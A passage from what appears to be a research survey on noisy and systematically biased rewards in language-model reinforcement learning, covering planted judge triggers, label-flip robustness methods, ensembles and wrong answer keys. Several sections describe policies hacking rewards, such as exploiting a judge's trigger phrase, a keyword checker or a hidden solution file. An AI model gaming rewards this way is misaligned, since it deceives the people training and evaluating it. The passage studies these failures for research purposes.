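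Real judges have many flaws at once, though, and planted flaws can interact in ways that testing each one separately would not predict. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rule against English, and the rejection took precedence when both applied. Qwen's learning was only delayed, because the model switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly". OLMo collapsed completely, although "Certainly" alone had caused only a plateau.

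The result also depends heavily on the choice of trigger. With the same task, model and algorithm, changing the trigger phrase can change the outcome from almost no harm to total collapse. A training method could look robust because the chosen trigger was rare, or because the method's designers knew what to look for. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) has the same limit. It plants shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and automatically flags any model that uses them, but it detects only the shortcuts its designers thought of. Testing a method on many triggers, including some that its developers have not seen, would make it less likely that the method looks robust because of a lucky choice.

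Most of these policies are also small. A stronger model might find triggers that a 4-billion-parameter model never produces, or solve the task so early that a trigger brings no extra reward. Gupta and Joshi's survey has little evidence about stronger models, since the trained policies it covers rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

Another weakness of CHERRL, which the arithmetic task avoids, is that its clean reward comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with biases of its own. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That is close agreement, but the judge could still consistently favour some feature that the policy could exploit unnoticed. In the medical run, training on the clean reward alone lowered the model's score on the WritingBench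 benchmark from 4.5 to 4.1. Specialising in medical answers could explain the drop, but so could a bias in the clean judge, and CHERRL lacks a more trusted score that could distinguish the two.

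## Methods built for noisy preference labels, tested on structured errors

The planted errors in the previous section corrupted scores during policy training. A reward model can also go wrong earlier, by learning from mistaken preference labels. Researchers have built separate methods for this problem. They usually test these methods by flipping some labels at random, but they have also tested a few on errors that follow a pattern.

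### What a flipped label does to a reward model

Most reward models learn from preference labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The loss is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice. Suppose A is better and the model scores it 3 points higher, which gives A a probability $P$ of 95.3%. The loss is then 0.05 for a correct label and 3.05 for a flipped one. The gradient from a correct label widens the score gap and has size $1-P$, or 0.047, while the gradient from a flipped label narrows the gap and has size $P$, or 0.953. At a 3-point gap, one flipped label therefore cancels about 20 correct ones.

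If careful annotators would always choose A, but a share ε of the labels is flipped, the training loss is lowest at $P = 1-\varepsilon$. The gap between the scores is then $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.4 at 40%. The gap is positive at any flip rate below 50%, so with enough labels, uniform flips shrink it without reversing it.

Systematic errors can reverse the preference a model learns. If annotators choose the worse answer 60% of the time when it is longer, the model learns to prefer the worse answer in those pairs. The error rate over the whole dataset could still be 10%.

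Experiments with language models show that random label flips shrink the gap between reward scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The average gap halved at a flip rate of 16% for one model and 33% for another. At a flip rate of 10%, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that accuracy on several datasets held up fairly well with 30% of labels flipped.

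Random flips can also increase a systematic error. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of the labels flipped. Labels carry no information at a flip rate of 50%, so the second figure overstates the effect at realistic rates, but it suggests that a reward model relies on surface features when its labels carry little information.

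Flipping a label therefore differs from flipping a verifier's verdict. The flipped label influences the training of a reward model, which then makes the same mistake each time it scores the same output, so a policy can learn to exploit that mistake.

### Filtering labels by disagreement

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removes suspect labels during training. It trains simulated robots using a teacher's choices between two short clips of behaviour. It extends PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm that treats every label as correct.

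RIME measures how strongly a label disagrees with the current reward model, as $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to that label. Let $\rho$ be the largest loss among the labels that RIME trusted at the last update. The model gives each of those labels a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so it gives the opposite label at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. A flipped copy would therefore have a disagreement of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, which is about $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$ when $\rho$ is small. RIME takes this as its threshold and adds a tolerance:

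$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the disagreements, and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.5, RIME drops labels that the model gives a probability below 4% at the start and below 11% later. If the probability is below 0.1%, RIME instead reverses the label and trains on it.

This approach suits uniform flips because they are scattered. When a label on an easy pair is wrong, most labels on similar pairs are right. Neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in those correct labels before they memorise exceptions, so the wrong label stands out.

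The filter fails in two cases. When the model rates two clips equally, either label has a disagreement of 0.69, below both thresholds in the example, so a wrong label passes. If most labels on some kind of pair are wrong, the model learns the wrong preference. The correct labels then disagree with the model, and RIME may drop or reverse them.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME mainly on uniform label flips, using six tasks, five error rates and ten runs per setting. With 30% of labels flipped, RIME had an 80% success rate on a button-pressing task, compared with 22% for PEBBLE, and scored 741 on a walking task, compared with 431. On Cheetah, a running task, the two methods tied on average across all error rates.

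Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on some errors that were not uniform. One simulated teacher from the B-Pref benchmark gives more weight to the end of each clip. Under this teacher, RIME scored 952 on the walking task, compared with 763 for PEBBLE. In another test, five students with no background in robotics labelled 100 pairs to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Their choices contradicted an expert-written reward function nearly 40% of the time, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly beat PEBBLE. This is encouraging evidence from real people, though it covers one task and few labels. Cheng and colleagues say the difference between human and simulated errors needs more study.

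### Flips that depend on the behaviour

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained RIME and three methods that have no filter on labels corrupted in several systematic ways, and compared the results with uniform flips. Three of the tasks involved walking or running robots from the DMControl benchmark, and three involved robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark. They flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of labels and ran each setting five times.

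The table describes the kinds of noise and gives final scores, with standard deviations, on the same running task, HalfCheetah, at a flip rate of 40%.

| Noise | Labels most likely to be wrong | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All equally | 309 ± 102 | 234 ± 145 |
| Distance | Pairs of similar clips | 270 ± 161 | 231 ± 102 |
| Encoded distance | Pairs that look similar after a neural network compresses them | 212 ± 107 | 239 ± 231 |
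| Magnitude | Pairs that differ greatly in the force applied at the joints | 114 ± 68 | 135 ± 110 |
| Margin | Pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally | 2 ± 5 | 188 ± 158 |
| Distance hybrid | Mix of distance and margin | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 280 ± 206 |
| Encoded-distance hybrid | Mix of encoded distance and margin | 251 ± 150 | 344 ± 105 |
| Magnitude hybrid | Mix of magnitude and margin | 79 ± 73 | 56 ± 69 |

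RIME's exact score fell from 308.52 under uniform flips to 0.04 under the distance hybrid, meaning it learned nothing. Margin noise was almost as damaging. Both kinds of noise concentrate errors where the reward model is uncertain, which is the first of the cases where the filter misses them.

An eighth kind of systematic noise uses the correct labels to choose flips that RIME's filter is likely to miss. It reduced RIME's score on HalfCheetah to 26, but on the walking robot it did less harm than uniform flips at every rate.

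At a flip rate of 10%, systematic noise lowered RIME's average score more than uniform noise did in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%) on the DMControl tasks. That share was 46% at a flip rate of 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. On the Meta-World tasks, systematic noise lowered the score more in all 15 comparisons at a flip rate of 10%.

These shares overstate how much independent evidence there is. All eight comparisons for a task and rate use the same five uniform runs, so a lucky uniform result makes every type of systematic noise look harmful. Many differences are also small compared with the spread between runs. On the four-legged robot at 10%, for example, RIME scored 575 ± 270 under uniform flips and 568 ± 168 under magnitude noise, and this counts as a case where magnitude noise did more harm. Li and colleagues also tuned the mix in the magnitude hybrid separately for each task and rate.

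Some systematic noise was easier to handle than uniform noise. On the walking robot at 40% noise, RIME scored 360 under distance noise and 120 under uniform flips. Confusing two similar clips does little harm to the reward model because they usually deserve similar rewards. Magnitude noise was often easier too, and Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect its pattern. An error rate counts every wrong label equally, although mislabelling two nearly identical clips does much less harm than mislabelling a success and a failure.

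### Does the filter keep its lead?

On HalfCheetah at 40%, RIME led PEBBLE by 75 points under uniform flips but trailed it by 280 under the distance hybrid. The 75-point lead is smaller than either method's standard deviation, so RIME may not really have been ahead, but its collapse under the hybrid is much clearer.

The next table shows how often RIME beat PEBBLE, since one reversal doesn't show how often the order changes. It covers the seven kinds of systematic noise that Li and colleagues tested on both methods, and the counts are based on the average final scores they report.

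| Task | RIME ahead under uniform flips | RIME ahead under systematic noise |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 1 of 4 | 20 of 28 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 of 4 | 10 of 28 |
| Four-legged robot | 4 of 4 | 24 of 28 |
| Total | 8 of 12 | 54 of 84 |

The totals are nearly the same, 67% and 64%, so RIME still had an overall advantage over PEBBLE. But results under uniform flips would often have led a researcher to choose the worse method for HalfCheetah, and to make the opposite mistake for the walking robot. Chance may explain part of this, since each task had only four uniform settings.

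Li and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that methods without a filter can beat RIME in most settings. They count a setting against RIME if any of the three other methods does better. This standard is demanding, because four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time. By the final scores in their tables, RIME failed to come first in 51 of 96 settings (53%).

Another weakness of the comparison is that RIME and PEBBLE received different wrong labels, because margin noise and the hybrids target pairs on which each learner's own reward model is uncertain. This adaptive noise tests whether a method can tolerate errors where it is weakest. Human labelers do not know which pairs the reward model is uncertain about, though they may hesitate over the same ones.

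Knowing the pattern of errors helps a great deal. On the walking robot with distance noise, Li and colleagues gave the method information about which pairs were likely to be mislabeled and what share to discard, and it consistently did better than RIME alone. In a real project, researchers would have to discover both facts themselves.

### Vision-language models as teachers

Li and colleagues also replaced the simulated teacher with vision-language models, which judged pairs of images. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and on a task where a robot arm moves a football into a goal. For each model, they ran a comparison that flipped labels uniformly at random at that model's error rate. Scores closer to zero are better on CartPole, and higher scores are better on the football task.

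| Task and teacher | Wrong labels | Score with model's labels | Score with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

On CartPole, the agent still learned the task from the smallest teacher's labels, even though almost half of them were wrong. Training failed completely when labels were flipped uniformly at random at the same rate. Most of the teacher's mistakes came from comparing poles leaning at nearly the same angle. In this case, a test with random flips would have greatly underestimated how well an agent could learn from a real source of labels.

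The result does not extend to the other teachers. On CartPole, labels flipped uniformly at random led to better scores than the two larger models' labels did, and no teacher solved the football task. Li and colleagues ran the larger teachers with only one random seed, so chance could explain the unexpected order of the football scores.

### Corrected losses for language models

Some language models learn from preference labels without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself and uses the change in each output's probability as its score. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adapts the method to random flips. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, it replaces the loss for a pair with

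$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss. On average, this equals the loss on correct labels. It is the same idea as Wang and colleagues' surrogate reward, and the denominator is again Youden's J.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same error rate. Suppose annotators are wrong 20% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the worse answer is longer. For those pairs, ordinary DPO puts a weight of 0.4 on the right preference and 0.6 on the wrong one. The correction with ε = 0.2 changes the weights to 0.33 and 0.67. In general, it divides the difference between the two weights by J, whichever preference has more weight. It therefore strengthens the majority preference for each kind of pair, including the kinds that annotators usually get wrong.

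*Provably Robust DPO* reports better results than ordinary DPO when labels are noisy, both on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's data. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) used the corrected loss to train reward models. Compared with the standard loss, it raised average accuracy over five test sets from 72.6% to 74.1% without injected flips and from 67.8% to 70.0% with 20% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, it was slightly less accurate than the standard loss, at 62.3% against 62.8%.

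Zhang and colleagues' own method filters the preference data with two reward models, each of which selects low-loss pairs for the other to train on. They use two because, they warn, a model that selects its own training data reinforces its own errors. They also present easy pairs first, to keep the two models at a similar level. Trained on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, their reward model reached 74.4% on RewardBench, compared with 67.6% for a single model that filtered its own data and 64.4% for a standard reward model.

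The gain was just as large on the original labels, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 77.6%. An estimated 20% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are already wrong, so the method seems to work on natural errors as well as injected flips. The gain could have other causes, because the method also changes the order of the data and keeps the better of the two models. Filtering can help only with errors on which the two models differ. If both are trained on labels from the same biased annotators, filtering will keep the biased labels.

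*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) gives related evidence for RIME's other step. It used measurements to mark labels in real preference data as incorrect, then reversed them, and the retrained reward model was more accurate on a validation set. These accuracy gains are useful but incomplete evidence, because Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier also improved on fixed outputs before a policy hacked it.

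Several methods do not assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat wrong labels as rare outliers and estimate a separate correction for each in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. They prove that the method finds the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed flip rate of 20% and a bias that affects a fixed share of pairs both violate this condition. Their experiments on robots and language models still found gains under several kinds of corruption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for flips that depend on the pair, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

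### Ensembles with and without flipped labels

An experiment on ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score the same output, comes closest to directly testing both problems. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward procedure twice, once with correct labels and once with 25% of them flipped. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

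The five reward models' scores were combined in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the models score one answer 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score a second answer 1.3. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.6 to 1.3, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.3 to 1. The second also ranks higher under the variance penalty with a multiplier of 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 1.44 reduces its score to 0.88, while the second answer's score stays at 1.3.

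With best-of-*n* sampling and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were correct and about 75% when a quarter of them were flipped. The two cautious rules kept the gold score from falling in both cases. The mean did so only with correct labels, and with flipped labels its gold score peaked and then declined.

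Randomly flipping preference labels thus made the reward easier to exploit, whereas uniformly flipping a verifier's verdicts would not. Disagreement within the ensemble also started much higher with flipped labels. All five models had learned from the same wrong labels, but those labels affected their scores differently, and the cautious rules used that disagreement.

The cautious rules also reduced overoptimisation with PPO, but they needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. With flipped labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

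Ensembles helped both with flipped labels and against overoptimisation. But the two tests share most of their set-up, and the proxies' errors vary between seeds, so an ensemble can detect them. As in other gold-model experiments, neither test included a bias shared by all annotators.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward model ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and that they generalised better when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. But the policies still hacked some rewards because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why adding members cannot fix this. As an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, so any bias in that average carries over to the policy.

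Independent label flips are a poor test for this failure because they do not push all the members towards the same mistake. If the members share a bias, all five could score a bad answer 4, and the answer would pass under all three of Coste and colleagues' rules.

Weight averaging is an alternative that takes less compute. WARM trains several reward models from the same starting point and averages their parameters into one model, so scoring an output takes no more compute than with a single reward model. If the models memorise different quirks of the data, averaging should weaken those quirks while preserving what the models have in common. This reasoning does not apply to a bias that the models share, which averaging would be expected to preserve.

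*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust reward models, InfoRM and RRM, in a setting where all three gave higher rewards to biased responses. During PPO, the share of biased responses rose with all three and reached 100% fastest with WARM. The share rose more slowly with InfoRM and RRM, but response quality also improved more slowly.

Other methods that followed ensembles estimate uncertainty within a single reward model. Yan and colleagues train a model with several output heads and, during PPO, combine its normal score with the lowest score from any head. They report better benchmark results and more stable long training runs than with standard training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares a newer model of this kind with Yan and colleagues' method and with ordinary ensembles on reward hacking. Disagreement between heads trained on the same labels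 has the same limit as disagreement between models.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests one method on both noisy feedback and hacking. The agent has five estimates of each action's long-run value, and three simulated annotators rate the rewards. The agent ranks actions by

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

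Here $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the five estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the annotators. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 2 and both weights are 0.5. An action with a value of 4, an annotator disagreement of 1.2 and no disagreement among the estimates therefore scores 4/2.2, or about 1.8, and ranks below an action with a value of 2 and no disagreement of either kind.

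In the noise test, Singha added Gaussian noise to the annotators' numerical ratings rather than flipping preference labels. As the noise increased from 0% to 30%, average safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 for standard methods but stayed between 0.3 and 0.4 with discounting.

The hacking test used a grid in which the agent was supposed to reach a goal worth 10 points. Some squares were traps that showed a reward of 4 but counted against the true objective. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times in the last 100 episodes and the discounting agent visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 10 visits for the discounting agent with the same grid size and number of episodes, so the absolute counts are hard to interpret.

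Both tests show large gains, but the design of the hacking test favours the method. One simulated annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so high disagreement marks the traps. This would be realistic only if human annotators always disagreed about outputs that exploit the reward. Users who agree that flattering answers are good would not produce that disagreement. The simulated annotators account for only part of the effect, however. On the smallest grid, discounting by the five value estimates alone reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4 per episode, and adding the annotators reduced them to about zero.

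On the smallest grid, the discounting agent apparently avoided the traps by earning almost no reward at all, without completing the task. Its true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent. Each step subtracts 0.1 points and an episode lasts at most 40 steps, so −4.0 is the return of an agent that wanders until time runs out. Reaching the goal would have given a positive return.

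## Noise corrections for verifiable rewards, tested on real errors

Wang and colleagues designed their surrogate reward for games and control tasks. Two teams have since adapted it to language models trained with a verifier. Both versions assume random errors, but researchers have also tested them on real reward models and wrong answer keys.

### The backward and forward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the verifier as a channel with one false positive rate and one false negative rate. But its motivating examples are systematic errors. A rule-based checker rejects 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3, and a single token can fool a judge model.

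Their backward correction is the surrogate reward again, so it requires both error rates and becomes noisier as J shrinks.

Their forward correction requires only the false negative rate, $e_+$. It weights each output so that the average update points in the same direction as under a correct reward. A weight $w$ of $e_+$ for accepted outputs and $e_+-1$ for rejected ones has this property:

$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid r^*=1] = (1-e_+)\,e_+ + e_+(e_+-1) = 0$$

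$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid r^*=0] = e_-e_+ + (1-e_-)(e_+-1) = -J$$

If a verifier rejects 30% of correct outputs (false negatives) and accepts 10% of incorrect ones (false positives), the correction gives accepted outputs a weight of 0.3 and rejected outputs a weight of −0.7. The average weight is then 0 for correct outputs and −0.6 for incorrect ones, so training pushes incorrect outputs down and, on average, leaves correct ones alone. The false positive rate changes only how strongly training pushes incorrect outputs down.

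Estimating the false negative rate during training takes fairly little compute. Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck answers that the rules rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. They add that both corrections are applied after GRPO's group normalisation, which avoids the cancellation described earlier.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also use the surrogate reward. It works unchanged in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For standard GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

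They get this estimate by subtracting the variance that the flips add from the variance of the surrogate rewards. In the example above, if 25% of outputs are right, the surrogate rewards have a variance of 0.52, of which the flips contribute 0.33. The remaining 0.19 is the variance of the true rewards. In a small group the estimate can be negative, so the method sets a minimum.

This method needs both error rates. To estimate them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data, spoil half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and count the reward model's mistakes. They apply the same two rates to every prompt.

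### Gains with random flips and with real reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct rewards at known rates. With Dr. GRPO, the correction improved accuracy in all 16 settings, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. They then replaced the flips with real reward models, converted the models' scores to 1 or 0, and used estimated error rates in the correction. The correction improved accuracy in all six of these settings, by 0.1 to 6.7 points.

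The table shows some of the Dr. GRPO results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy without the correction, then with it.

| Source of errors | False positives | False negatives | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| Random flips | 20% | 30% | 65.9% → 70.6% | 53.0% → 68.5% |
| Llama-based reward model | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
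| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |

The second and third rows compare random and natural errors at nearly the same measured rates. The real reward model's errors did less harm than the random flips, and the correction gained less than half as much with them. But the same version won in both cases, so a test with random flips would have been enough to choose between training with the correction and training without it.

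The last two rows show that a higher J does not always lead to a more accurate policy. AceMath has the higher J, 0.59 against 0.46, yet both policies ended up less accurate when trained with it. With random flips on GSM8K, by contrast, accuracy without the correction always fell as J fell. One possible reason for the reversal is that El Mansouri and colleagues measured the false positive rates on deliberately spoiled answers, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

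The gains were smallest on APPS, a set of programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs. One policy improved from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other from 8.6% to 8.7%.

These gains are weak evidence that the real errors were random, because of what the correction does in Dr. GRPO. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant in the surrogate, which leaves

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_G)}{J}$$

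Every advantage keeps its sign and grows by the same factor, $1/J$. With a KL penalty $\beta$, this is equivalent to lowering the penalty to $J\beta$ and multiplying the learning rate by $1/J$. For AceMath, an uncorrected run with a 41% weaker penalty and a 70% higher learning rate would make the same updates. A stronger reward signal can help regardless of the pattern of errors, but no factor can make the policy prefer a right output to a wrong one that the reward model also accepts.

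Some of the differences may also be due to chance. In standard GRPO, the surrogate without the new variance estimate computes the same advantages as no correction, so the two should perform identically. In El Mansouri and colleagues' tests, this version scored 3.7 points lower than no correction with the Llama-based reward model and 0.8 points higher with AceMath. They take the drop as evidence that the variance estimate is necessary, but it more likely comes from chance or a software detail. The drop is also larger than the full correction's gains, which were under 3 points.

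Cai and colleagues' gains also shrink with real verifiers. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the checker was made to reject correct answers depending on their format, and the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. This injected error is systematic, so the method can help even when its assumptions don't hold. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

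Correcting individual verdicts works about as well. *TinyV* trains with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. Nobody has reported how many wrong answers this model accepts. The two sets of results come from different experiments, so they don't show which approach is better.

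According to Gupta and Joshi, neither correction has been tested on false positives that a model can exploit. The keyword checker shows why this matters. Its J starts at 0.8, so the backward correction gives accepted outputs a reward of 1 and rejected ones −0.25. A wrong answer with the keyword therefore still earns the maximum reward. If the user keeps re-estimating the error rates as more outputs include the keyword, J approaches zero and the correction magnifies the training updates that favour the keyword.

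### Error rates that differ between questions

As tested, both methods treat the verifier's error rates as the same for every question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) provides evidence against this for rule-based checkers. The 0.53 correlation mentioned earlier comes from this study, which examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

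The correlation depends on the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and pairs, and 0.69 for square roots. Xin notes that errors could still be independent within each question, because pooling easy and hard questions creates a correlation by itself. Even then, a correction that uses a single pair of rates would be wrong, because the rates would differ between questions.

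Suppose a checker accepts every correct whole-number answer but rejects 60% of correct interval answers, and one question in six calls for an interval. The average false negative rate is then 10%. If there are no false positives, J is 0.9, and the correction multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by 1.11. Whole-number questions then get 111% of the clean signal on average and interval questions get 44%, so the policy still learns much less from the interval questions.

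The practical effect may often be small. Xin calculated advantages under four configurations of rule-based checkers, and even the two that differed most gave an advantage opposite signs in only 0.83% of groups. The configurations share many errors, though, so this comparison doesn't show how often they are all wrong.

### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong answer key is a harder case because it causes the same grading error every time the question appears. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* studies this kind of error and includes the most direct test of the forward correction.

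Zhu and Kang started with a dataset from the dispute over spurious rewards, whose answer keys contained supposedly wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They checked 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise that two answers were equal.

Zhu and Kang then re-verified the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge compared these with the supposedly wrong label. Zhu and Kang inspected samples of 100 and revised the judge's instructions until a fresh sample contained no mistakes. They removed 16.4% of the labels because they turned out to be correct, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

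Next, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American mathematics competition, than with training on correct labels. Rewarding format alone worked at least as well as using the wrong labels, so checking answers against those labels had not helped the policy. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

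The policy easily satisfied the wrong labels because they were its own usual mistakes. It earned 149% more reward on them than on correct labels. With several tries at each problem, it solved up to 6.1 points fewer problems than the untrained model.

Random labels did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising because a policy's output rarely matches a random label, and a group in which every output earns zero has no effect. The damage may occur because GRPO gives rare matches a large weight. If one output in a group of 16 matches the label by accident, its advantage is +3.9.

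### Five remedies at 50% noise

Zhu and Kang then mixed correct and wrong labels equally and tried five alternatives to plain GRPO:

- Dr. GRPO
- DAPO, which skips groups with identical rewards and clips increases and decreases differently
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping to the advantages
- truncated importance sampling, which corrects for differences between the software that generates outputs and the software that trains on them
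- Cai and colleagues' forward correction

All five methods ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. No method beat plain GRPO on the same noisy labels by more than 2 points on all benchmarks. A method that helped a lot on only one benchmark would fail this strict criterion, but with several tries per problem, none solved more problems than plain GRPO either.

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates and it still failed, so poor estimates can't be the reason. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong number 20% of the time. If the answer key contains that wrong number, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts 20 of every 70 wrong ones. On this question, the false negative rate is 100%, the false positive rate is 29% and J is −0.29. On a question with a correct key, J is 1.

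If half of the keys are wrong and the policy is equally accurate on questions with wrong and correct keys, the overall false negative rate is 50%. The forward correction then gives every accepted output a weight of +0.5 and every rejected output a weight of −0.5. A popular wrong number that matches a wrong key therefore gets the same reward as a right answer that matches a correct key. To avoid this, the method would have to know which keys are wrong, not just how many.

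*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) tries to repair noisy labels. It distinguishes wrong labels that the policy can produce from those it can't, and finds that early in training, accuracy improves similarly on questions with correct labels and questions with wrong ones. Its method uses this early progress to replace suspect labels as training continues, and the paper reports better reasoning at various noise rates.

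Wrong labels of this kind can be less harmful. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, in seven combinations of model and subject. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most results stayed close to those with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

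These results partly conflict with Zhu and Kang's finding that no level of noise was safe. The disagreement is smaller at low noise rates, since a loss of 1.5 points could also count as close to the clean result. At high rates, the effect seems to depend heavily on the model and task.

### Human mistakes in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested natural errors in Text2SQL, a task in which a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in the database language SQL. They took 600 random training examples from the BIRD dataset. One researcher proposed a correction to each faulty example, a second checked it, and a third settled the two cases where they disagreed. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

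They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters separately on the original and the corrected examples, and tested them on 498 other BIRD questions with corrected answers. Training on the original examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The forward correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO, and with one model, GPT-OSS-120B, it did significantly worse. Policies trained on the original examples with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples.

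The two runs differed only in the correctness of their examples, so this is one of the cleanest measurements of how much natural errors reduce performance. A small part of the gap could have another cause. Questions about databases are often ambiguous, and if the people who corrected the training and test sets resolved ambiguities in the same way, the corrected examples also taught the policy which interpretations the test would accept.

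The mathematics experiment had predicted the direction of both results, but not the size of the loss. With every label wrong, the average loss in mathematics was 9.8 points, while one Text2SQL model lost 12.1 points with 62% of its examples wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that injected errors can be informative if they have the right structure. Like human annotation errors, each of its injected errors was a plausible wrong answer that stayed attached to its question.

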